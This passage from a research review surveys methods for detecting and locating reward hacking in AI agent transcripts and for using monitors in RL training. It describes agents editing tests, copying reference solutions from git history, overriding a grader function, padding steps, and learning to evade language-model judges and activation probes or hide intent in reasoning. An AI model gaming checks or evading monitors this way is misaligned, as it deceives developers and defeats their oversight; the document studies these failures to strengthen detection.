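### Marking the onset

HackBench labels the commands that execute a hack, so it doesn't test whether a monitor can find the earlier point where the run went wrong. OpenClawBench has explicit rules for marking that point. For it, Liu and colleagues collected 31,264 runs in which agents built on six open-weight models used software tools to complete tasks from an existing benchmark. They labeled process anomalies, such as ignoring an error or writing to a file before resolving an ambiguity in the request. These are signs of unreliable work, and most involve no attempt to game a grader.

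The annotation guideline tells annotators to mark the onset at the earliest step where someone could plausibly have intervened and prevented the problem. That step may come well before the visible symptom. For example, a failed tool call may reveal an unsupported assumption the agent made several steps earlier, in which case the onset is the assumption. Annotators can leave the onset blank if the evidence doesn't support a precise position.

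The full annotation form has separate labels for the earliest recoverable step and the earliest harmful step. If the coding agent decided at step 4 to change the test and edited it at step 5, step 4 would be the earliest recoverable step and step 5 the earliest harmful one. The public dataset contains only the earliest harmful step, so a detector trained on it would learn to point to the edit. Rolling an agent back to before it formed the plan would require the label for the earliest recoverable step.

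A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, produced the released labels. To check them, two people independently labeled 140 runs and resolved some of their disagreements through adjudication. The model and the human consensus both considered 103 of these runs anomalous, and in 97 of the 103 (94%) they placed the onset within one step of each other. This figure measures the quality of the labels. Liu and colleagues' own detector judges only whole runs, and they report no score for any detector's accuracy in locating the onset.

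The 94% figure excludes runs where the model and the people disagreed about whether anything was wrong. Allowing an error of one step also makes a correct answer much easier to get by chance when runs are short. A random guess would count as correct half the time in a six-step run whose onset is step 5, but only about 1% of the time in a run of 264 commands. Liu and colleagues trained their detector on inputs of at most 8,192 tokens, a small fraction of the length of a typical HackBench transcript.

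The results for whole runs show how much a monitor's performance depends on learning the annotators' rules. On the main test set, where about 15% of runs are anomalous, GPT-5.4 flagged 42%. It caught 81% of the anomalous runs, but most of its flags were wrong, so its F1 was only 0.43. A 12-billion-parameter Gemma model fine-tuned on the dataset caught the same share while flagging only 18% of runs, which raised F1 to 0.73. That result may be somewhat optimistic, because the researchers used the same test set to choose the training schedule.

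Without any training, adding a written guide with full definitions to the prompt raised F1 on 300 human-labeled runs from 0.29 to 0.56 for GPT-5.4, from 0.35 to 0.60 for Kimi K3, and from 0.30 to 0.70 for MiniMax-M3. The fine-tuned detector scored 0.58 without the guide. Only 25 of the 300 runs were anomalous, so the exact scores are uncertain, but all three models improved substantially. HackBench's prompt defines reward hacking in a few sentences, so a fuller guide might improve its scores too.

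### Evidence outside the transcript

A monitor with perfect instructions could still fail if the transcript lacks the evidence it needs. The clearest evidence comes from BenchShield, in which Zheng and colleagues tested whether a detector could tell apart runs where the agent used an exploit and runs where the exploit was merely available. A detector that read only the transcript was right 36% of the time. BenchShield, which also uses records from the system running the evaluation, was right 96% of the time.

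An accuracy of 36% is surprisingly low, because always giving the more common answer to a yes-or-no question would be right at least half the time. The transcripts may therefore have misled the detector. Conspicuous but harmless actions, such as the abandoned cache edit in the Lean run, could have this effect.

The system's records cover several things that transcripts leave out:

- the files that the host made available to the agent
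- the changes that the host accepted
- the material that went into the grader
- the source of the reward
- the logs and feedback that the agent could see

In the coding run, for example, the transcript up to submission could be identical whether the official grader reads the edited test file or its own copy. A reviewer could find the edit without a record of the grader's inputs, but would need one to learn whether the exploit worked.

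BenchShield can also return a verdict of insufficient evidence. Its other three verdicts cover runs that passed its checks, runs where an exploit was available, and runs where the agent used one. A monitor that must answer yes or no has to guess when there is too little evidence to tell.

System records don't reveal every exploit. In the telecom task, the copied labels had the right file name and format and reached the grader by the permitted route, so the records showed nothing improper. Detecting the exploit required recognizing that the downloaded files contained the answers. BenchShield leaves judgments like this to a language model, which it gives only the relevant part of the evidence. The download would also appear in the agent's transcript, so the transcript may be the better place to find this exploit.

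BenchShield's developers measured the 96% on their own collection of 456 labeled runs, 69% of which contain reward hacking. It applies to verdicts on runs, not to locating the step where an exploit occurred. BenchShield can still help narrow the search, because it examines the task's files and permissions for ways to influence the grade before any agent starts. Depending on the benchmark, this analysis recovered 77% to 100% of the exploit paths people had identified. If it showed that only the test file and the test runner's settings could affect the coding grade, a reviewer could start with the commands that touched either one.

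### Matching commands to the submission

Evidence inside the run can also link a command to the reward without relying on the agent's explanation. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026), Luo, Luu and colleagues at Scale AI audited 3,810 passing runs on five agent benchmarks. They found that agents often got the reference solution from a repository's git history, the record of past changes to its code.

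Before a language model judges a run, a program searches it for signs of an exploit, such as access to git history, contact with outside hosts, and use of files that the grader depends on. If the agent ran a command to read the git history, the program compares the command's output with what the agent submitted. A close match is strong evidence that the command supplied the answer. This comparison works well for copying, but it would miss the test edit in the coding run, where the agent copied nothing.

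Luo and colleagues trace each confirmed exploit to the part of the environment that made it possible. To test a repair, they rebuild the task with only that part changed and replay the recorded exploit. This gives better evidence of cause than Belenky and colleagues' method of deleting an action from a transcript, because the environment responds to the change. If the replayed exploit no longer earns a reward, the repaired part was necessary for that exploit.

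Even then, the same answer may be available elsewhere. In one case, a repair blocked the recorded exploit but left the protected information reachable by another path. Luo and colleagues therefore also run new agents on each repaired task and audit any that pass. In their three case studies, no new attempt reached the protected information after the final repairs.

### How much the agent's reasoning helps

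Terminal-Wrench, the collection of command-line runs that Belenky and colleagues used, includes a test of how much a judge relies on the agent's own words. A language-model judge's AUC fell from 0.9679 with full transcripts to 0.9168 after the researchers removed the agents' reasoning, so the chance that it would rank an honest run as more suspicious than a hacked one rose from about 3% to 8%.

Without the reasoning, the performance of Belenky and colleagues' small detector fell much more than the larger judge's. The larger judge could apparently recognize many exploits from the commands and their output. Terminal-Wrench's agents had instructions to hack, so they may have done so more openly than an agent that discovers a loophole during ordinary work, which would make their exploits easier to recognize.

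These labels also apply to whole runs, so they don't show whether the judge would still identify the right step. Removing the reasoning could make the onset much harder to find even when the exploit step remains obvious.

### Comparing a run with others

A judge may also do better when it can compare several attempts. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) gave models coding runs either one at a time or in groups. The best model, GPT-5.2, had a detection rate of 45% with single runs and 63% with groups.

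The coding example suggests why. An edit to the expected value is easier for the judge to flag if it also sees attempts in which the agent repaired the function and left the test alone. But if most of the runs in a group edit the test, the comparison could make the exploit look normal. This could easily happen late in training, after the policy has learned to edit the test for reward.

Comparing runs during training can show when an exploit became common. Wang, Hao and colleagues could do this in their June 2026 work because they had added the judge's bias themselves and knew what the reward would have been without it. For an unplanned exploit, a developer would need a second, trusted grader for comparison. This would still identify only a training update, but it could help a reviewer choose which transcripts to read. Early successful runs from around that update might show how the policy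 first carried out the exploit, before it became routine and perhaps shorter.

### Disagreement about the labels

Accuracy also depends on what annotators count as an exploit, and their standards differ. Luo and colleagues sort passing runs into legitimate passes, unearned passes and violations. A violation requires evidence that the agent knowingly used a concrete method of bypassing or misleading the evaluation, and that the method affected the grade or was meant to. If any of this evidence is missing, they don't count the run as reward hacking, though the pass can still be unearned.

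Suppose the coding agent edits the test because it wrongly believes the expected value is out of date. Under Gomez's rule, any edit to the test file is reward hacking. HackBench's definition, which concerns how the agent obtained the reward, might also include the edit. Luo and colleagues would probably call the pass unearned, because they lack evidence that the agent knew it was cheating. A monitor that locates this edit could therefore be right or wrong, depending on which definition was used to label it.

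People using the same rules can still differ. Two of the researchers independently judged 39 runs and agreed on whether the pass was legitimate in 34 of them (87%). Cohen's kappa was only 0.25, which implies that chance alone would produce about 83% agreement, so most runs must have fallen into the same category. In every disagreement, the same person was the harsher judge. With the full set of three labels, the two people agreed on 31 runs, and the automated system matched all 31 verdicts, but this comparison leaves out the disputed runs, which are the hardest.

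### Why the figures are so far apart

The main results answer different questions.

| Test | Question | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackBench | Which commands carried out the hack? | Transcript | F1 of 65% for the best model |
| OpenClawBench label audit | Do the automatic and human onsets agree within one step? | Transcript | 94% |
| OpenClawBench detectors | Is the run anomalous? | Transcript | F1 of 43% for GPT-5.4, 73% after fine-tuning a smaller model |
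| BenchShield | Did the agent use an exploit? | Transcript, or system records | 36% or 96% accuracy |
| Terminal-Wrench | Does the hacked run look more suspicious than the honest one? | Transcript with or without reasoning | AUC of 0.97 or 0.92 |
| Contrastive benchmark | Does the run contain a hack? | One run, or a group | 45% or 63% detection rate |

Only HackBench scores a model on naming the exploit step, so its 65% is the most relevant figure, though it comes from long research runs that all contain a hack. The AUC of 0.97 looks much better partly because it measures only how well the judge ranks runs. The judge doesn't have to choose a cutoff for flagging runs, and naming a step doesn't affect its score.

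A monitor's usefulness also depends on the share of runs that contain exploits. In Luo and colleagues' audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a set of coding tasks, Anthropic's Fable 5 had a confirmed violation on 73% of the tasks compared. Its successor, Fable 5.1, had one on 11%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had none on 96 tasks. These comparisons are rough because the researchers didn't give every model the same network access or agent software, and they counted only tasks that the models passed. Fable 5.1 failed some of the tasks on which Fable 5 had cheated. But on the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed, Fable 5 had violations on 67%, so most of the drop remains.

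To see the effect, imagine a monitor that flags 80% of hacked runs and 10% of honest ones, and suppose that the rates for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 applied to individual runs. The probability that a flagged run really contains a hack would be

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Fable 5:}\quad & \frac{0.8 \times 0.73}{0.8 \times 0.73 + 0.1 \times 0.27} \approx 96\%,\\
\text{Fable 5.1:}\quad & \frac{0.8 \times 0.11}{0.8 \times 0.11 + 0.1 \times 0.89} \approx 50\%.
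\end{aligned}
$$

Half of the monitor's flags on the newer model were false alarms, which a reviewer who had learned to trust it on the older model would not expect. Those runs contained no exploit, so any command the monitor named as one would be wrong.

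## What happens when the located step is used in training

A reviewer who knows that step 5 is the exploit can repair the grader. A developer can also use the location in training to make the policy less likely to repeat that action. Whether this helps depends on where the penalty is applied, how often the exploit is located correctly, and how the policy responds to the penalty.

### Penalizing the run or the step

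In the earlier group of four attempts at the bug fix, the six-step run and an honest repair each receive a reward of 1, and two honest failures receive 0. GRPO gives every step of the six-step run an advantage of +1.

Suppose a monitor detects the exploit and the developer imposes a penalty of 2. If the penalty applies to the whole run, the four rewards become −1, 1, 0 and 0, and every step of the six-step run gets an advantage of −1.41. If it applies only to the step that the monitor flags, the developer subtracts 2 from that step's advantage and leaves the others unchanged.

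| Step | No penalty | Penalty on the run | Penalty on step 5 | Penalty on step 4 by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | +1 | −1.41 | +1 | +1 |
| 4 | +1 | −1.41 | +1 | −1 |
| 5 (the exploit) | +1 | −1.41 | −1 | +1 |
| 6 | +1 | −1.41 | +1 | +1 |

The penalty on the run also discourages the honest work in steps 1 to 4. As before, the effects on steps that all four attempts share roughly cancel, but steps that only this run contains get the full −1.41.

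The penalty on step 5 avoids penalizing honest steps only if the monitor locates the exploit correctly. If the monitor flags step 4 instead, training discourages running the tests and encourages editing them. With a penalty of size $P$ and a probability $c$ that the monitor flags the exploit step, the edit's expected advantage is $1 - Pc$, so training discourages the edit only if $P > 1/c$. A monitor that is right 40% of the time would need a penalty above 2.5, and the other 60% of those penalties would apply to honest steps. The best monitor on HackBench had an average precision of only about 70%.

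A located penalty also leaves unearned credit on the other steps. Step 3 is a repair that doesn't work, yet it keeps its +1. The developer could first set the run's reward to 0, so that every step gets −0.58, as in the two honest failures, and then add the penalty at step 5. A mistaken location would then do less damage, because setting the reward to 0 requires only a correct verdict on the run.

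### Rewarding the work before the first error

In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested a related use of step location on math problems. Their method, Verifiable Prefix Policy Optimization (VPPO), uses a PRM only to find the first wrong step in a solution whose final answer is wrong, then gives partial credit to the work before that step.

Of 3,000 failed solutions examined from training, 88% had at least one correct step before the first error, and the correct opening averaged 34% of the steps. Outcome-only training discourages all of these correct steps.

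They also found that on 8 of the 30 problems in the 2025 AIME competition, the model had failed all 32 attempts but got the right answer at least once when it continued from the correct part of a failed solution. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the model got 32 continuations from each failed solution, or up to 1,024 further attempts per problem.

VPPO gives each token the reward

$$r_t=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if it ends a correct solution},\\ \alpha & \text{if it ends the rewarded part of a wrong solution},\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

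with $\alpha = 0.5$. Each token's credit is the reward still to come, so tokens in a correct solution get 1, tokens in the rewarded part of a wrong one get 0.5, and tokens after that part get 0. VPPO then subtracts the group's average.

Suppose one of four solutions is correct and gets a reward of 1, while the first 34% of each wrong solution gets 0.5 and the rest gets 0. The wrong solutions then average 0.17, and the whole group averages 0.38. Subtracting the group average leaves +0.62 for the correct solution, +0.12 for the rewarded parts of the wrong ones, and −0.38 for everything after those parts. If two solutions are correct, the group average rises to about 0.59 and the value for the rewarded parts falls to −0.09. For a more capable, instruction-tuned model, the researchers raise such negative values to 0.

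The researchers compared VPPO with outcome-only GRPO and with two methods that turn PRM feedback into one number for the whole solution. "Mixed" combines the average step score with the correctness of the answer. "RTS" gives a wrong solution more reward if a larger share of its steps come before the first error. The results are average percentage accuracies on eight mathematics benchmarks.

| Policy | GRPO | Mixed | RTS | VPPO |
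|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7 | 31.8 | 32.4 | 35.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6 | 35.2 | 35.0 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.9 | 39.8 | 43.1 | 44.8 |

VPPO beats GRPO by a modest 1.4 to 1.9 points. The comparison with RTS is more relevant to location, because both methods use the position of the first error but only VPPO gives different steps different credit. VPPO beats RTS by 1.7 to 3.0 points, although it also normalizes rewards differently.

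The policy still learned to exploit VPPO, which identifies steps by the literal labels "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on. It split a large step containing an error into many small ones, most of them correct, so more of the solution earned credit. Liu and colleagues reduced this by withholding credit from the last stretch of text before the error, equal in length to the problem statement. They acknowledge that the method still depends on how the policy labels its steps.

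For exploits, the larger problem is that VPPO examines only rollouts the grader marks wrong. The six-step coding run passes, so every step gets the full reward of 1, and in the group of four the test edit gets an advantage of +0.5 or slightly less. VPPO would examine the run only if the exploit failed, for instance because the grader used its own copy of the tests. Even then, the attempted exploit could get partial credit if the PRM scored steps 1 to 5 as correct.

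A developer could adapt VPPO by treating a flagged run as a failure and crediting only the steps before the exploit. If the six steps are equally long and the two failed attempts get no partial credit, steps 1 to 4 would get +0.17 and steps 5 and 6 −0.33. Liu and colleagues did not test anything like this, and the method would require a monitor that can find exploits in runs that pass the grader.

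### Using step scores only when every attempt fails

VeriGate, Agrawal and colleagues' method, uses a PRM's step scores only when every attempt at a problem fails the answer check, because GRPO then has no difference in reward to learn from. If some attempts pass and others fail, it uses ordinary GRPO without the PRM. It also leaves the PRM out if all attempts pass.

This happens often on hard problems. A policy that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail all eight attempts about 66% of the time. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy failed every attempt on 45.6% of the MATH problems before training, and still did on 39.9% after one pass through the data.

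In those groups, VeriGate gives each step the sum of its own PRM score and all later ones:

$$c_{i,j}=\sum_{k=j}^{S_i} r_{i,k},$$

where $r_{i,k}$ is the score of step $k$ in solution $i$, and $S_i$ is the number of steps. It then subtracts the average of these sums across the group and divides by their standard deviation.

The researchers report average gains of about 20% for the 1.5-billion-parameter policy and 12% for the 7-billion-parameter policy. These are averages of relative changes, so raising the larger policy's AIME score from 6.67% to 10% (from two problems to three) counts as a gain of about 50%. In absolute terms, average accuracy on the six benchmarks rose from 24.8% to 27.8% for the smaller policy and from 42.0% to 43.6% for the larger.

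Most of the protection seems to come from using the PRM only when every attempt fails, rather than from step-level credit. The smaller policy averaged 10.0% accuracy when it trained on one combined PRM score per solution. Using that score only when every attempt failed raised its accuracy to 26.7%, about one point below VeriGate.

Agrawal and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to every $c_{i,j}$ in a group, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves the advantages unchanged. They argue that this removes one common way to hack a PRM, but the result doesn't cover a policy that adds steps. Suppose one failed solution has two steps, another has four, and every step scores 0.5. The scores from the opening step onward sum to 1.0 in the short solution and 2.0 in the long one, which normalize to −0.16 and +1.72. The policy can therefore gain by padding its solutions, and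 this same problem with summing led PURE to use the minimum instead.

VeriGate also does not protect against an exploit that works. Once one attempt passes by editing the test and another fails, the update depends only on the grader's scores, and training encourages the edit. If every attempt edits the test, all receive a reward of 1 and nothing in the update discourages the edit. A PRM that recognized tampering could help only while every attempt was still failing. VeriGate has this limitation because it assumes that the answer check is trustworthy, which is reasonable for the mathematics problems in the experiments.

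### Tool-call rewards that can only subtract

Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Lean4AgenticRL*, limit what a step score can earn in another way. They trained coding and terminal agents with three rewards:

- The outcome reward, $\alpha$, is +1 if the run passes and −1 if it fails.
- The stage reward, $\beta$, is +1 or −1 depending on whether a stage of the work, such as reproducing a bug, met its goal.
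- The tool-call reward, $\gamma$, is −1 for a step that breaks one of six rules and 0 otherwise.

A language model judges many of the stage goals, while programs check the tool calls. The stage reward changes the outcome reward by 0.5 in a passing run and 0.2 in a failing one. A rule violation caps the step's reward at −1.

| Run | Stage goal met | Stage goal missed | Step breaks a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
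| Passing | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Failing | −0.8 | −1.2 | −1 or −1.2 |

An agent earns nothing for passing the tool-call checker, so it gains nothing from $\gamma$ by padding a run with harmless commands. The researchers added this penalty because agents could mislead the stage judge with empty routines, such as rerunning the same test several times to look as if they had tried repeated fixes.

They trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model for 30 steps with and without the penalty. The model solved 56.0% of SWE-Bench Verified, a human-checked set of 500 coding problems, with the penalty and 49.4% without it. The repeated commands that the penalty targets almost disappeared when it was used, but became 66.8% more common than before training when it wasn't.

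The full method raised the score of a longer-trained version of this model from 44.0% to 64.2% on the same benchmark. A 27-billion-parameter model improved only from 83.0% to 84.2% on that benchmark, but from 69.6% to 77.3% on the terminal tasks in TerminalBench 2.1. These gains come from the whole system, so the 30-step comparison is better evidence of the penalty's effect.

The six rules target repeated commands, commands that do nothing, commands or scripts that only print fixed text, steps without an action, and reruns when nothing has changed. None of them covers editing a test, and the six-step run breaks none of them because the agent edits a file before each rerun of the tests. The stage judge might detect that the function still returns 10, but missing a stage goal lowers a passing run's reward only to 0.5, well above the −0.8 that an honest failure can receive.

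A rule against writing to the test file would be easy to add and would locate step 5 exactly. But the researchers turn off the stage and tool-call rewards in groups where more than 0% and less than 75% of the runs pass, so even a perfect rule would have no effect in a group of four with two passing runs. The rule's penalty would have to apply at every pass rate to stop an exploit while it is spreading.

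### Penalizing and screening whole responses

These methods all assume the outcome is mostly trustworthy. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, studied what happens when it isn't. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on three tasks with loopholes and repeated each experiment with ten random seeds.

In the coding task, the prompt names the function that will check the model's program, `run_tests()`. If the model defines its own function with that name, its version replaces the real check. The model earns 3 for passing and 0.5 for code that compiles. In the other two tasks, it can gain by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis or by filling a biography with invented facts.

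The monitors were language-model judges and *probes*, which are small classifiers that read the model's internal states. The researchers compared three ways to use a monitor, with these results on the coding task:

| Intervention | Effect on a response | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | Subtracts a set amount if the monitor flags it | Most runs still learned to hack at the standard setting |
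| Proportional penalty | Subtracts more as the monitor's score rises | Less hacking, but 40% of runs collapsed at the highest weight with a probe |
| Screening | Leaves flagged responses out of the update | Some runs still hacked, and judges gained no benefit over a penalty |

A "run" here means a whole training run. The collapsed policies had learned to write useless responses that the probe didn't flag, such as a program that prints "Hello, world!". These responses resemble the empty answers that PRMs rewarded in mathematics.

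The fixed penalty also hurt task performance. With a judge, the trained model ended slightly above its starting performance but far below a model trained without the loophole. With a probe, it ended slightly below where it started.

The monitors' accuracy before training poorly predicted how well they would work. The main judge was right on 86% of test responses, yet simulated monitors that were right 70% or 90% of the time matched or beat the real ones. The simulated monitors made random mistakes, so the policy had no pattern to exploit.

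With a 90% accurate simulated monitor, a penalty of 3 and an honest solve rate of 35%, the expected rewards are

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{hacking:}\quad & 0.5 + 3 - 0.9\times 3 = 0.8,\\
\text{honest attempt:}\quad & 0.5 + 0.35\times 3 - 0.1\times 3 = 1.25.
\end{aligned}
$$

Honest work earns more reward than hacking, but by the same arithmetic, hacking would earn more if the monitor's accuracy fell below about 83%. A real monitor's accuracy can start above that level and drop below it as the policy shifts toward the hacks the monitor misses.

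Wong and colleagues looked for what had changed in the responses that fooled the judge. An explanation followed the code in 5% of hacks without a monitor and 29% with one, and printed test results with labels rose from 5% to 21%. Each feature correlated only very weakly with the judge's mistakes, so no single feature explains much of the evasion. The evasion also carried over to judges not used in training. Accuracy fell by 43% for the training judge and by 30% to 34% for three others.

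Even screening with perfect labels failed in four of the ten runs. The labels marked a response as a hack only if it replaced the tests and failed the real ones. Responses that replaced the tests but solved the problem stayed in training, as did failed attempts to cheat, so the policy still learned to replace the tests. Labels for an exploit step would need to cover the action itself, as HackTrace's behavior labels do, whether or not it earned an undeserved reward.

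Using easier problems lowered the share of unmonitored runs that learned to hack from 100% to 60%. The researchers then combined easier problems with more sensitive monitors and either a stronger judge or, for probes, screening. On the medical task, this lowered the hacking rate by 22 to 23 percentage points compared with no monitor, to about the level of a model trained without the loophole, and reduced performance by at most 1.2 points. On the biography task, the judge lowered hacking by 86 points, but the probe lowered it by only 9. Wong and colleagues still conclude that no intervention removed hacking completely without affecting performance.

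Each intervention penalized or removed a whole response, which was a single program or message rather than a series of actions. The study therefore can't show whether penalizing the located step would have worked better.

One result was that interventions that gave the policy more information about the monitor's judgments suppressed more hacking but also carried a greater risk of evasion. A penalty on one command gives the policy more precise information about what the monitor flagged than a penalty on a run of 264 commands, so it might stop the exploit faster or teach the policy to disguise that command faster.

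### When training teaches a model to hide

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that training against a monitor that reads a model's reasoning can teach the model to hide its intent while it continues to hack. In the coding run, such training might remove the sentence at step 4 where the agent plans to change the test but leave the edit at step 5, so a reviewer could still find the exploit step but not the onset.

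Wong and colleagues summarize later studies that found that hiding the reasoning from the monitor doesn't fully solve this. Drori and colleagues (2026) showed that reasoning can become misleading even when the monitor reads only the model's output. Gupta and Jenner (2025) found that a model can change its internal states to evade a probe when the probe supplies most of the reward. Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) found the same when training optimizes directly against the probe.

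Wong and colleagues found that an ordinary penalty is enough to make a policy evade a probe. In their coding runs, the policy first found hacks that the probe already missed. Its internal states shifted in a way that lowered the probe's score only after hacking had become common. The shift was larger when the penalty made up more of the reward, and screening prevented it. The shift was concentrated around the layer that the probe read, and scores from probes at more distant layers did not drop.

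The monitor's training data also matters. A probe trained on hacks from the same coding task prevented hacking, although the internal states still shifted on new seeds. HackTrace also learned from examples of the behavior it was meant to catch, and its strong penalties sharply reduced cheating. The probe that failed in Wong and colleagues' coding runs had learned from examples of deception and sycophancy in other settings. So evasion isn't inevitable, but a developer who already has examples of the exploit is in a much better position than a developer trying to catch an unknown exploit.

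### Diagnosis or reward

A located step is safer to use for diagnosis than as a reward, mainly because mistakes do less harm. If a monitor flags the wrong step, a reviewer loses a little time, but in training the same mistake can reward the exploit in every similar run. A monitor used only for diagnosis is also more likely to keep working, because its output doesn't affect the reward and so the policy can't learn directly from it.

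Diagnosis can also prevent more exploits than a penalty. Once the developer locks the test file, no later rollout can earn reward by editing it. A penalty leaves the loophole open, so the policy can still earn reward from any version of the exploit that the monitor misses.

But locking a file can't fix every grader. In the medical task, the reward favors agreeing with the patient, and a grader that can't reliably judge medical accuracy may have no simple fix. Reviewers also can't read every rollout, and a policy may learn an exploit long before anyone finds the cause. Every unmonitored run on the standard coding problems in Wong and colleagues' study ended in hacking, so doing nothing during training is also risky.

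Withholding reward from a flagged run is a reasonable compromise because it doesn't depend on locating the exploit exactly. Screening goes a little further and keeps the run out of the update, but it can also discard useful honest work, and it did not reliably stop hacking. A reviewer can then examine the located step.

The case for penalizing the step itself is strongest when a program can identify the forbidden action, such as a write to a protected test file. The program identifies the responsible command directly, and polite comments or a convincing explanation can't change the result. The developer would still need to keep searching for exploits the rule doesn't cover.

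A learned monitor is better suited to that search, preferably one that has had no role in training. Keeping it separate helps but doesn't guarantee independence, since the three unused judges became less accurate. Developers can also weaken the monitor indirectly if they keep changing the training setup until it finds nothing. Checking a sample of runs by hand or against hidden tests would show whether the exploits had stopped or the monitor was only missing them.
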